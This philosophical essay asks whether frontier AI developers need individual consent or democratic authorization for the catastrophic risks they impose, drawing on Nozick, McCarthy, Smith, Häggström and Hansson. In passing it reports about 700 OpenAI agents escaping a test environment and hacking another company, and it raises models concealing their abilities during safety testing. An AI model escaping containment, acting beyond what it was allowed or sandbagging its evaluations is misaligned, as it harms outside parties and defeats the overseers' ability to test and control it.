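# Consent and democratic authorization for the risks that frontier AI imposes on the public

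## What risk is being imposed, and what would count as permission?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, do most of that work, and some of their own leaders and researchers think it could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of the people who would suffer have no part in the work. Whether the companies need these people's permission, and what could count as permission, is a problem in moral and political philosophy that is much older than AI. The same problem arises with surgery, nuclear power, airports, and lighting a fire beside someone else's house.

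Public debate about AI often frames the problem in terms of voting. The best-known instance is an interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which first aired on 16 November 2025, according to Yidio's television listing, *60 Minutes Season 58 Episode 8* (2025). The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, said that nobody had voted on this, or got together and agreed that they wanted such a massive change to society. Amodei said he could not agree more. Cooper then asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei replied. "Honestly, no one." The conservative American site Townhall prints the fullest wording of the exchange. Amodei also said that his unease at a few companies making these decisions was one reason he had always argued for regulation, as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025).

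Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, makes a similar-sounding but different complaint. A Daily Maverick column quotes him as saying that six people are determining the future for eight billion "without their consent". A referendum would answer Cooper's complaint but not Harris's, if he means his words literally, because a vote also binds the people who lose it, whereas each person gives consent for herself.

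### The risk

In the *60 Minutes* interview summarized in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he worries about AI's economic effects, its misuse, and losing control of the model.

Loss of control is the risk behind most talk of extinction. People increasingly let AI "agents", programs that carry out long tasks on their own, pursue goals without supervision. An agent may take a route to its goal that its user would have forbidden, and the damage this can do grows with the agent's responsibilities. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives an example from the summer of 2026, when about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another AI company to solve a problem. That company was Hugging Face, and the agents were supposed to be working in an isolated test environment. The episode killed nobody.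 It is evidence that agents can escape control in this way, but poor evidence of how much harm they could do.

Researchers who talk of extinction are mostly talking about superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that is smarter than human beings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), describes the risk from current models as low. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he worries about superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. So the gravest part of the risk comes more from building successors than from the products people now use. This makes it hard to say when the risky act takes place, because training this year's model may not by itself expose anyone to extinction,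 but each step makes the next one possible.

People could misuse AI even if it stays under human control. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests each new Claude model for dangers, told *60 Minutes* that his team looks especially at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He added that the capabilities that would help someone make a biological weapon would usually help make vaccines too. On the economic side, Amodei thinks AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment sharply up.

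These harms differ in whether they can be remedied, which matters for permission. Legislatures often deal with lost jobs, and they can tax those who gain, compensate those who lose, and change course after a bad year. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no later election in which to change course.

The same people also expect large benefits. Amodei has spoken of cures for most cancers, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubled human lifespan. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the worry, now stresses the benefits too, telling New Humanist that any path to a really great future passes through superintelligence sooner or later. Most people who bear the risk therefore also stand to gain, unlike those harmed when a factory poisons a river for the benefit of shareholders upstream. But the prospect of benefit doesn't settle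 the question of permission, since a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation expected to help her.

### How likely is the catastrophe?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in inventing modern machine learning, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher,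 gave no figure but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

New Humanist lists some older estimates. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which need not mean extinction, at 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment within a hundred years was 5 per cent, assuming someone builds superintelligence. Hinton's earlier estimate was 10 per cent within thirty years unless governments regulate strongly. He later agreed that someone else's estimate of 10 per cent within ten years was reasonable. Taken at face value, his two statements imply that the yearly chance roughly tripled, but his agreement with someone else's number is probably too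 weak a basis for that comparison.

Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, puts the probability of doom well below 1 per cent, lower than that of an asteroid strike. Other critics think talk of doom distracts from the harm AI already does. Some suspect the warnings are self-interested. When Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had stopped a largely automated cyberattack, LeCun accused it of frightening legislators into regulating open-source models out of existence. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected in September 2026 that some of the messaging was marketing, with OpenAI and Anthropic both approaching stock-market listings. Coxon, by contrast, says executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Critics can have interests too, as LeCun's employer published open models.

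Even without the motives, the numbers would be weakly grounded. No one has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and each figure expresses a degree of belief. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the percentage lends scientific authority to a claim without data behind it. The estimates also refer to different events over different periods, some of them conditional on others. In a September 2026 CNN interview, covered in International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei declined to give a single number because it would make the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments choose. He thinks the chance is very low on the right path and possibly higher than Hubinger's 10 per cent on the wrong one. He has a point,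 but it is an awkward one for a developer to make, because the outcome depends partly on his own company's conduct.

With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction comes to 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in ten thousand still comes to 800,000. On any view that multiplies probabilities by numbers of deaths, a sceptic has to show that the probability is minute, not just that the 10 per cent is guesswork. LeCun believes it is minute. If he is right, the extinction risk needs no more permission than the ordinary small dangers of daily life, and only misuse and upheaval are left to argue about.

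The builders' own beliefs about the risk also matter, whatever the true figure. A man who fires into a thicket, thinking there is a one in ten chance that a child is behind it, does wrong even if no child is there. Similarly, a developer who accepts Hubinger's estimate and goes ahead has to justify taking a 10 per cent chance, while one who has reasonable grounds for accepting LeCun's has much less to justify.

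### Consent, authorization and the rest

Several words that people use interchangeably in this debate have different meanings. Three ordinary cases illustrate the differences: a surgeon proposes an operation, a neighbour lights a bonfire on a dry evening, and a government wants to build an airport near a town.

**Risk imposition** is exposing someone else to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm happens. A neighbour whose fire sends sparks toward the house next door imposes a risk on the people inside, even if every spark dies on the lawn. Philosophers disagree about whether he has done anything to them if no harm follows. The answer matters for AI because the feared catastrophe may never happen.

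**Consent** is a person's own act of permission. Cutting someone open without it is a grave wrong, and common-law courts treat it as battery. A patient's consent makes the same incision treatment because the surgeon owes her a duty not to cut her, and she can release him from it. Since he owes the duty to her, nobody else can ordinarily release him, including her employer or a majority of the ward. Her consent covers only what she agreed to, so agreeing to a hernia repair does not permit the removal of a kidney, and she may change her mind until the anaesthetic takes hold.

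For consent to be valid, four things have to hold.

- Competence: she can understand the decision and weigh it. A small child or a delirious patient cannot.
- Information: she knows what the surgeon means to do and what the serious risks are. She doesn't need a medical degree, but a surgeon who hides a one-in-ten chance of death has not obtained her consent to that chance.
- Freedom: she could refuse without someone punishing her for it, and refusing would actually stop the operation.
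- An act: she says yes, signs, or does something that both sides understand as a yes. Privately being in favour is not consent, and neither is failing to object to a plan she has never heard of.

Consent can also be *implied*, or inferred from conduct, as when a patient holds out her arm for the needle. *Hypothetical* consent is the permission a reasonable person would give if asked. It involves no act by anyone, so it is an open question whether it is a kind of consent at all.

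The airport example shows why societies do not rely on consent alone. Thousands of households will live with the noise and a small chance of a crash. If the government needed consent from each of them, a single refusal could block any runway or railway, so a parliament or planning authority decides for everyone. **Democratic authorization** is permission given on behalf of a population by a procedure in which its members have an equal say, and it binds those who voted against. A household that opposed the airport has not consented to it, but it still may not obstruct the runway. On its face, an opinion poll, such as the recent ones on superintelligence, provides neither consent nor democratic authorization, because it records attitudes and does not decide anything.

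**Legitimacy** is an institution's standing to make decisions for others, as distinct from whether a given decision is right. A properly elected council has it even when it picks a foolish site for an airport, and a minister who took a bribe lacks it even if he picks the best site. **Permissibility** is whether an act is morally allowed, all things considered. The bonfire is probably permissible although the neighbour asked no one and no assembly voted on it, and a surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim who cannot consent. Consent or a vote also doesn't guarantee that an act is permissible. A surgeon who sells a willing, well-informed patient a useless operation still acts badly, and a council that decides by a properly conducted majority vote to send every flight over the poorest district may wrong the people who live there.

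An activity can be legal because no law prohibits it, even though no one has decided to permit it. CBS noted in November 2025 that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety.

### Two different complaints

Some objections to frontier AI concern whether the risk wrongs the individuals who bear it, and others concern who has the standing to decide for a population. Coxon makes both. When he says that the companies are gambling with our lives, he is accusing them of wronging people. When he calls the race to superintelligence a gamble that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack" (an office messaging service), he is objecting to where the decision is made, and that objection would hold even if the gamble were a good one. Cooper's questions are entirely about who should decide, and so is most of Amodei's reply on CNN, where he called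 for a better balance between government and private control of a technology that "belongs to all of us". Regulation of the sort he wants might put the decision into more legitimate hands, but it might not answer the objection of someone who never agreed to a one-in-ten chance of death.

Defenders of the companies can reply on either front, and the Townhall piece that reprints the exchange replies on the second. It argues that nobody elected Amodei or Altman and nobody should have, because votes confer legitimacy but an economy depends on competence, and a fearful public voting on each invention would soon put an end to invention. On this view, developers answer instead to the market, which punishes bad risks, and to a government that regulates the effects of what they build.

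The argument is persuasive against holding a referendum on every new product, and it fits the bonfire, since life would stop if people had to ask before everything they did. But customers can punish a bad risk only afterwards, by leaving. That works for a faulty phone, but it does little for bystanders who were never customers, and nothing if the harm is extinction. The Townhall piece also concedes that democracy should decide who holds power and how far that power reaches. This concession matters more than its author seems to notice, because people who fear a loss of control fear that power will pass to systems nobody can remove. If LeCun is right about the danger, frontier AI is an industry like others and Townhall's argument mostly succeeds, but if Hubinger is right, building it is the kind of decision that the piece itself assigns to democracy.

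People can object to a risk because whoever imposed it had no authority to decide, or because it wrongs those who bear it, and answering one objection doesn't settle the other. If a chemist secretly added a safe dose of fluoride to a town's reservoir and the children's teeth improved, he would have harmed no one, but the townspeople could still object that the decision wasn't his. If the town council voted openly and fairly to store explosives under one street, it would have had the authority to decide where explosives go, but the street's residents could still object that it had no right to do this to them. Their claim would be that some risks need the agreement of each person who bears them, however fair the vote. If frontier AI imposes risks of that kind, no parliament could authorize them.

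## Does exposing people to a risk require their consent?

Residents who object to explosives under their street, no matter how fair the vote was, are claiming a right that the council cannot waive for them. Most moral philosophers accept that people have a right not to be killed or injured by others. It is much less clear that they have a right not to be endangered by others when nobody knows whether the danger will cause injury. If they have no such right, AI developers don't need anyone's consent to risk a catastrophe, and any complaint against them must have another basis.

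### The case for a right against risk

Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, starts from this case because the stranger seems to have a grievance despite suffering neither injury nor fear. The man's enjoyment could not justify what he did, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right. Since the stranger came to no harm, the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself.

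Some philosophers doubt that a risk in itself affects the person who bears it. Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) reconstructs an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry that talk of risk reflects ignorance. Suppose a quarter of the men who breathe a certain toxin at work fall ill. On Perry's view, this happens because a quarter of them have traits that make them susceptible. Each man either has those traits or lacks them, so the 25 per cent risk is not a further fact about him.

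The first nuclear test is a good example to check this argument against. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They went ahead in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, so in Perry's sense the test never put the world in danger. But the people who ordered it didn't know that, and it would be odd if everyone alive in 1945 had no complaint just because the physics turned out in their favour. Perry denies that risks are harms, but in later work he argues that imposing one can still infringe a right, because people have an interest in the security of their lives as well as in staying alive.

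Two other accounts make the loss more direct. According to the survey of the dispute in Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure to a risk lowers a person's welfare whether or not the harm occurs, and John Oberdiek holds that it narrows her options and so her autonomy. On Oberdiek's view, someone who mines a footpath takes it away from the people who use it, including a walker who happens to step between the mines. If he is right, a developer who imposes a one-in-ten risk of death on everyone takes away their option of living without that danger, even if the catastrophe never comes.

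*Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (McCarthy, 1997) defends the strongest version of the right, the Risk Thesis, which holds that everyone has a right that others not impose risks of harm on them, however small. McCarthy's main argument is that this right would explain moral judgements people already share. It would explain why a scientist may expose someone to radiation only with her consent, why she may use proportionate force against a scientist who tries to do so without it, and why the state may punish that scientist.

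### The paralysis problem

If people have a right not to be exposed to any risk, many everyday activities infringe it. Someone who makes toast has some chance, around one in billions by Smith's estimate, of starting a fire that kills the neighbour. Driving to work, turning on a gas stove and flying over a house also put others at risk.

Almost everything anyone does plainly imposes some risk on someone. If people have a right against every imposition of risk, however small, and it is wrong to infringe a right without the holder's consent, then almost everything is wrong unless everyone put at risk has agreed to it, and often nobody can say who those people are. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Since the conclusion is absurd, anyone who wants to keep a right against risk has to weaken one of those two assumptions.

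The modern discussion begins with Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends strong individual rights and a minimal state. Nozick saw that risk was a serious difficulty for this view. His tradition holds that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so it sets no minimum for harms that are certain. It is therefore hard to see what principle could justify a minimum for harms that are merely possible, such as a rule that an act violates a person's rights when its expected harm to her (the probability multiplied by the size of the harm) exceeds a fixed amount.

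Judith Jarvis Thomson, a leading theorist of rights, also doubted that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. She thought that a right against only high risks would have a vague boundary, and that accepting rights against risk would multiply rights to a troubling degree.

AI developers can use the paralysis problem to argue that, since people may make toast without their neighbours' consent, OpenAI may release a model without the world's consent. This defence works only if the amendment to the consent requirement that permits making toast also permits releasing the model, and there are several possible amendments.

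### How small is small enough?

The simplest way to amend the right against risk is to add a threshold, so that people have a right against high risks but not low ones. Making toast would then be permissible despite the tiny risk of fire to the neighbors, while playing Russian roulette on someone, with a one in six chance of death, would not. Regulators in other industries set numerical limits like this, but they have legal authority to choose a number. Philosophers were looking for a threshold that could be justified without such authority.

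Even with a specific number, a threshold gives strange results. Smith imagines a man who picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a single bullet, and fires at his victim. With six chambers to a revolver, the victim's chance of dying is one in 600,000. If the threshold were one in 500,000, the man would infringe no right, even if he fired only for fun.

A threshold can also give strange results when options affect different numbers of people. In McCarthy's example, a polluter wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. If he tips it into a pond, his one neighbour bears a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each bear a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between those two figures, only using the pond infringes a right. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river has a nearly two-in-three chance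 of killing someone.

A threshold on each person's risk handles extinction even less well. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Each person then bears the same risk as each person beside the river. But Häggström multiplies that chance by eight billion people and gets 8,000 expected deaths, a terrible toll for a single technical product, compared with one expected death by the river. The river deaths would also probably happen one at a time, whereas the AI would kill either nobody or everybody. The threshold accounts for neither difference, so a developer cannot justify the risk just by showing how little it adds to any one person's chance of dying.

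Häggström does not treat the figure of 8,000 as decisive, because it comes from multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss. As in Pascal's Wager, a tiny chance of an immense outcome then outweighs every other consideration, and decision theorists have never agreed on how far to trust such calculations. He notes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. If AI had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization, he would not be concerned. He also leaves out future generations, which would make the total far larger, because he considers them unnecessary to the argument when everyone now living is at risk. Doubts about such calculations help the developer only if the probability really is tiny, not if it is 2 or 10 per cent.

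Häggström puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, and says that developers should have to show convincingly that it is small before they release a model. Developers could fairly object that nobody can prove the absence of a danger that has never occurred, and that inventors rarely have to meet such a requirement. But toaster manufacturers can point to a record of fires, and if they misjudge the risk, the damage is limited to a few houses. The case for making whoever creates a danger show that it is small grows stronger as it becomes harder to learn from failure.

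Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, is unusual in having put a number on the risk of extinction he would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His limit is 2 per cent. Häggström reports that Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for a person's limit in 2023. Aaronson reasons that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and that the hope of AI saving people from them justifies a risk of that size.

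A mountaineer who accepts a 2 per cent chance of dying on a climb has consented only for herself, and she may not force a stranger to join her. How much danger a person will accept in return for a hoped-for benefit depends on her age, her health, whom she loves and how she feels about gambling. A man dying of an incurable cancer could reasonably accept far more than the mother of a small child. But an extinction risk cannot be adjusted for each person. If the companies run the 2 per cent risk that Aaronson would accept, they also impose it on people who would have accepted only one in ten thousand. His figure might amount to his own consent, but it does not establish that the companies may expose those people to the risk.

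Aaronson's 2 per cent is more than a personal preference, because he gives a reason for it that applies to other people. If AI removed more than two percentage points of extinction risk from other sources, it would make everyone safer, and the cautious mother would be better off accepting it by her own standards. But knowing whether it would do so requires estimating how likely humanity is to die out without AI and how much of that danger AI would remove. If AI doesn't reduce other risks by at least as much as it adds, accepting it means trading some chance of survival for cures and wealth, and people's Faust parameters for that trade differ.

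Another problem is that the risk accumulates when the figure is applied to each release separately. If each release has a probability *p* of causing extinction, given that humanity has survived the earlier ones, the chance of extinction over *n* releases is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 2 per cent a release, the total reaches 18 per cent after ten releases and passes 50 per cent with the 35th. Häggström says only that "a few dozen" releases would be enough. He points out that a developer who thinks 2 per cent acceptable for GPT-5 would presumably think the same for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and that the makers of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek could reason the same way. To keep the total at 2 per cent over 35 releases, the risk from each would have to stay below roughly one in 1,700.

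The calculation does not refute Aaronson, whose figure covers AI development as a whole. A developer could also reject the assumption that every release adds a new 2 per cent risk. The 2 per cent might instead reflect doubt about a single underlying fact, such as whether systems of this kind turn against their makers at all. Each safe release would then be evidence that later ones will be safe, and in the extreme case the total risk would never rise above 2 per cent. But each new model is more capable than the last, so the safe releases so far show mainly that the earlier models were too weak or too well-behaved to cause a catastrophe.

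Even if every AI company stayed within a sensible risk limit, somebody would have to divide the total risk between them. Nozick observed that risky acts by different people may each be too minor to worry anyone but together pose a real threat, for which no one person is responsible. He concluded that deciding which acts to allow seems to require some central apparatus, and he admitted that people without a government have none. The main AI companies are subject to governments, but a threshold that each company applies to itself does not control the total.

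### Infringing the right and paying for it

McCarthy accepts a right against every risk but rejects the second premise, that infringing a right without consent is always wrong. Suppose you fall ill while your neighbour is on holiday, and only a drug in her house will save you. You may take it without her consent, but you owe her compensation afterwards. Thomson took this debt as a sign that you infringed her right, even though you were permitted to. On this view, an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is.

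McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 0.1 chance of a ten-unit harm is the same burden as a 0.01 chance of a hundred-unit harm. Making toast burdens a neighbour so little that the pleasure of eating it justifies the risk, while speeding is justified only in an emergency. Some exposures, such as high doses of radiation, are so bad that ordinarily no amount of good would justify them.

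This avoids the paralysis, but it lets a benefit as small as a slice of toast override people's rights. Smith finds that unacceptable, and he raises a stronger objection by comparing a Sunday drive that imposes a one-in-a-million risk on someone living by the road with a game of Russian roulette played on the same person with a million-chamber gun. The risk is equal and the pleasure could be too, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference is intention, because the roulette player means to impose the risk and the driver only foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who plays the million-chamber game on his neighbour because someone offers him toast for doing it. The man wants only the toast, but he still does something monstrous. If Smith is right, the fact that no AI developer intends a catastrophe does little to justify the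 risks they impose.

The benefits that McCarthy would weigh against the risk may nevertheless be very large. Thomson considered a further condition, that at least one person should gain more than the bearer of the burden loses. Frontier AI could meet this condition. If it produced a cure for a cancer that would otherwise kill someone within a year, she might gain far more than a healthy person loses by bearing a small extra risk. Whether that gain is enough depends on the size of the risk and on whether extinction belongs with the radiation cases. McCarthy also says that someone who may permissibly infringe a right should normally still seek consent first, unless doing so would be unduly onerous. Asking eight billion people would certainly be unduly onerous, and if everyone had to agree, any one person could veto the project. But a duty to ask where it is practical is weaker than a duty to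 obtain everyone's agreement, and AI developers could seek consent much more than they have.

Compensation is a worse problem for developers. Nozick set out three options for a risky act: prohibit it, allow it if the agent pays anyone actually harmed, or allow it if the agent pays everyone exposed. Paying everyone exposed is fairer where the harm is death, since the dead cannot be paid. But calculating and settling what each person owes every other for the risks they impose would cost far more than most risky acts are worth. The philosopher Sune Holm raises this as an objection to McCarthy: if making toast creates a debt to the neighbours, having to settle such debts brings back the paralysis. Holm also finds serious practical difficulties with thresholds, and thinks the problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say where the line falls and why. Handfield and Pisciotta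 are more hopeful about McCarthy's approach. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, they describe it as a promising moral basis for the law of negligence.

Paying only the people who are harmed is cheaper than paying everyone exposed to the risk, and it is roughly how the law treats road accidents. For deaths, Nozick suggested that a person could sell, while alive, the right to any payment that would fall due if someone else's risky act killed her. This requires a solvent company that outlives her and someone to run it, which extinction rules out. Even a catastrophe that killed a hundred million people would bankrupt any developer long before it had paid all the compensation it owed. Compensation remains a serious option for lost jobs.

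Compensation for the risk of extinction would have to be paid in advance. Giving everyone in the world a thousand dollars would cost about eight trillion dollars. Developers would probably say that they compensate people in kind, with free assistants now and cures for diseases later, and this argument has some merit. But nobody negotiated the exchange, and people who never use the products still bear the risk.

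### Harm that would need explaining

Smith's own solution is to change what "risk" means, so that it depends on whether a harm would be a normal outcome of an act, not on how often the harm would occur. In the case of the 100,000 revolvers, the bullet has to be in some chamber, and finding it in the one that fires would be no more surprising than finding it in any other. The victim's death would therefore be a normal outcome that needs no special explanation, just as any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable but needs no special explanation when it comes up. If the neighbour died because of a slice of toast, people would want to know how it happened, including whether the wiring was faulty and why nobody raised the alarm, so that death would be an abnormal outcome.

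Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. Making toast does not infringe this right, because it would cause a fire only if something abnormal happened, such as a wiring fault. Playing Russian roulette does infringe it, even with so many revolvers to choose from that the chance of harm is tiny. Spreading a risk across a group does not avoid infringing the right, because if it would be normal for someone in the group to be harmed, there is some member for whom it would be normal. The account also fits ordinary ideas of responsibility, since a harm that depends on faulty wiring is not wholly the toast-maker's doing.

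Developers and critics could usefully argue about whether an AI catastrophe would be abnormal, even without agreeing on its probability. A developer would say that one could happen only if a model had dangerous aims, safety tests failed to reveal them, monitoring missed the warning signs and nobody managed to shut the system down. Smith allows for this kind of defence. If a fence and the threat of prosecution keep people away from a polluted river, any harm from the water needs explaining, because the victim must first have got past the fence. Misuse may partly fit this pattern too, since a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon is an intervening agent who bears guilt of his own.

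But a safeguard makes its own failure abnormal only if people have good reason to rely on it. Häggström argues that they have little reason to rely on the tests developers run before release, because no finite set of tests covers everything users will do with a model, and a capable enough model might conceal its abilities during testing. If he is right, it would need little explanation if a model passed its tests and still proved dangerous. The same applies to containment. Some 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment in the summer of 2026, and the next escape will need less explanation than that one did.

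Much also depends on how one describes the act, and Smith admits that a complete theory would need to address this further. Mass death would be a bizarre result of "releasing a chatbot", but a less bizarre result of "building a machine more capable than people, without a reliable way of giving it the right goals". A developer might also object that, on this account, even a one-in-a-trillion chance infringes a right if the outcome would need no explanation. Smith notes that one can combine his account with one based on probability, so that a risk infringes a right if it is either highly probable or normal in his sense. On the combined view, a developer who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could hardly deny infringing a right by calling that outcome abnormal.

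### A fair exchange of risks

Another approach justifies everyday risks by what people get in return for bearing them. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested, as Nozick reports, that people would agree to a system in which everyone may impose "normal" risks of death on everyone else. Drivers, for example, accept the danger they pose to one another, and all of them are better off than if nobody could drive. Nozick treated this arrangement as a fallback in case paying for every risk proved too costly, and thought it would be slightly unfair all the time and seriously unfair in some kinds of cases. For example, a child killed by a car has borne the system's risks without ever having the chance to impose any.

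Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Making toast and driving carefully meet this condition. Playing Russian roulette on someone fails it, because the victim gains nothing from living in a society that allows it. The proposal requires neither a numerical threshold nor payments between neighbours. I think most readers will find it the most promising of the repairs for the dangers of ordinary life, but it fits frontier AI badly in some respects and better in others.

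A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill AI developers and their families too, but sharing a danger is different from exchanging dangers. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver would die too, but he still has to ask his passengers. In an exchange, a farmer in Malawi would be as free to endanger AI executives as they are to endanger him, and nobody wants a world in which everyone is free to risk extinction. Developers can reply that the exchange runs through technology as a whole. Societies have long accepted risks from one another's power stations, aircraft and laboratories because each benefited from the others' work. That is a fair description of many technologies, but none of those examples endangers everyone in the exchange at once.

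The developers have a better case on benefit. The cures that Amodei hopes for would go to people who bear the risk, and useful technology tends to spread beyond the country that invented it. But Hansson's condition concerns the advantage to each person exposed, and some people may gain little even if the total benefit is large. Someone too poor to buy the new medicines, or whose job disappears, bears the same chance of death as a shareholder. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* gives a reason for caution even where the benefits are real, arguing that both law and ordinary morality rank avoiding harm above providing benefits. A defender of AI could answer that cancer is harm too, and that people will die because of a delay. Those deaths are real, but a developer who goes slowly does not inflict them, whereas a developer whose system escapes would bear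 a large share of responsibility for what it did.

People can reduce many risks by their own choices, such as avoiding motorways or moving away from an airport, but nobody can move away from a superintelligence. Its developers could slow down or stop. They often reply that a rival would then build the same thing, so their own contribution to the danger is small, or even negative if they are more careful than the rival. This is a serious objection to the claim that a given company imposes the whole risk. Smith similarly counts as the toast-maker's risk only the chance of death that making toast adds to the existing danger of fire. But if several companies are in the race, each can make the same argument, and the public still bears the total risk.

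A theory built only around the people at risk would overlook the rights of developers. Steigleder argues that people have a right not to be exposed to risk without sufficient reason, but also a right, within limits, to do things that endanger others, because banning every risky act would severely restrict everyone's freedom. Nozick thought that when society forbids someone an ordinary and important activity because he is more dangerous at it than others, it should compensate him for the disadvantage. On this view, someone barred from driving because of epilepsy could claim the cost of taxis, but a manufacturer whose neighbours stop it from using an efficient but very risky process could claim nothing, because running such a process is not a normal part of people's lives.

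By that test, using AI at work is becoming more like driving, while training the most powerful models resembles the manufacturer's process. Nozick worried that the result depends on how the activity is described, since the manufacturer could say that he was only earning a living. A frontier developer could likewise say that it was only writing software, but that description omits the danger, which is the reason anyone proposed to stop the activity.

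## Have the people exposed consented, and could they?

Even if frontier AI infringes a right against risk, its developers could still be acting permissibly if the people exposed had waived that right. The American philosopher Douglas MacLean put consent at the centre of the ethics of public risk in *Risk and Consent* (1982), which deals with centralized decisions, where one body exposes a great many people to a danger. He argued that such decisions need a justification and that the consent of the people affected is the most promising one. But he thought it impossible to get actual consent from so many people, so he set out three models of indirect consent, each able to justify more than the last but also more controversial.

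MacLean's *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* (1986) is mainly about regulators. MacLean pointed out that legislatures set up most regulatory agencies, but not to do whatever they please, and asked how an agency could show that its decisions rest on the consent of the governed. A company that trains a model it considers dangerous makes an equally centralized decision, and it has less basis for claiming consent because no legislature gave it the job.

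In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher of technology Pak-Hang Wong draws on MacLean's work to discuss a case closer to AI. The paper concerns proposals to counter climate change by deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. The effects would reach everyone on Earth and last for generations. Wong considers explicit, implied and hypothetical consent. Following the anthropologist Steve Rayner, he suggests that the model people prefer tends to match their politics. Explicit consent suits supporters of direct democracy, implied consent suits believers in markets, and hypothetical consent suits hierarchies. Defending AI companies on the grounds that they answer to their customers comes close to relying on implied consent.

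### Asking everyone

Wong doubts that anyone could obtain explicit consent to climate engineering, and most of his reasons apply to AI. No one could reach everyone affected, some of whom do not exist yet, or expect them all to agree. It is also hard to inform people properly about effects that scientists do not understand, or to call their agreement free when they cannot opt out.

Lack of knowledge is probably the least of these problems. A patient can validly consent to the first trial of a drug if the doctors tell her that nobody knows what it will do to her, but not if they falsely reassure her. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette describes a radioactive waste site at Maxey Flats, Kentucky, whose operators told citizens that plutonium would take 24,000 years to travel half an inch. Less than ten years after the site opened, plutonium had travelled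 two miles beyond it. Anyone who accepted the site on the operators' word had not consented to the actual risk. AI companies could avoid this by telling people how widely the estimates of extinction risk differ and how little evidence supports any of them.

A much more serious problem is that people cannot opt out. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent works in the clinic but not for decisions about whole populations. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping other patients from having theirs. But a runway affects every household nearby, so if each had to consent, one refusal would stop it for everyone. This **veto problem** gets worse as more people are exposed. If only one person in ten million refused the risks of frontier AI, 800 people worldwide could each stop it, and some of them might be holding out for money.

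Häggström applies Hansson's argument to AI. He says that giving everyone a veto would stop the technological progress that has created so much wealth. But Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent at all if people have no veto, because they have lost the right to opt out.

Requiring everyone's consent for every engineering project would have stopped the railways, but the requirement could be limited to projects with a serious chance of killing everyone. That rule would have stopped very little so far, so someone who thinks AI might cause extinction can demand unanimity without opposing progress in general. Even this narrower rule, though, would let one person decide for eight billion, including people dying of diseases that AI might cure.

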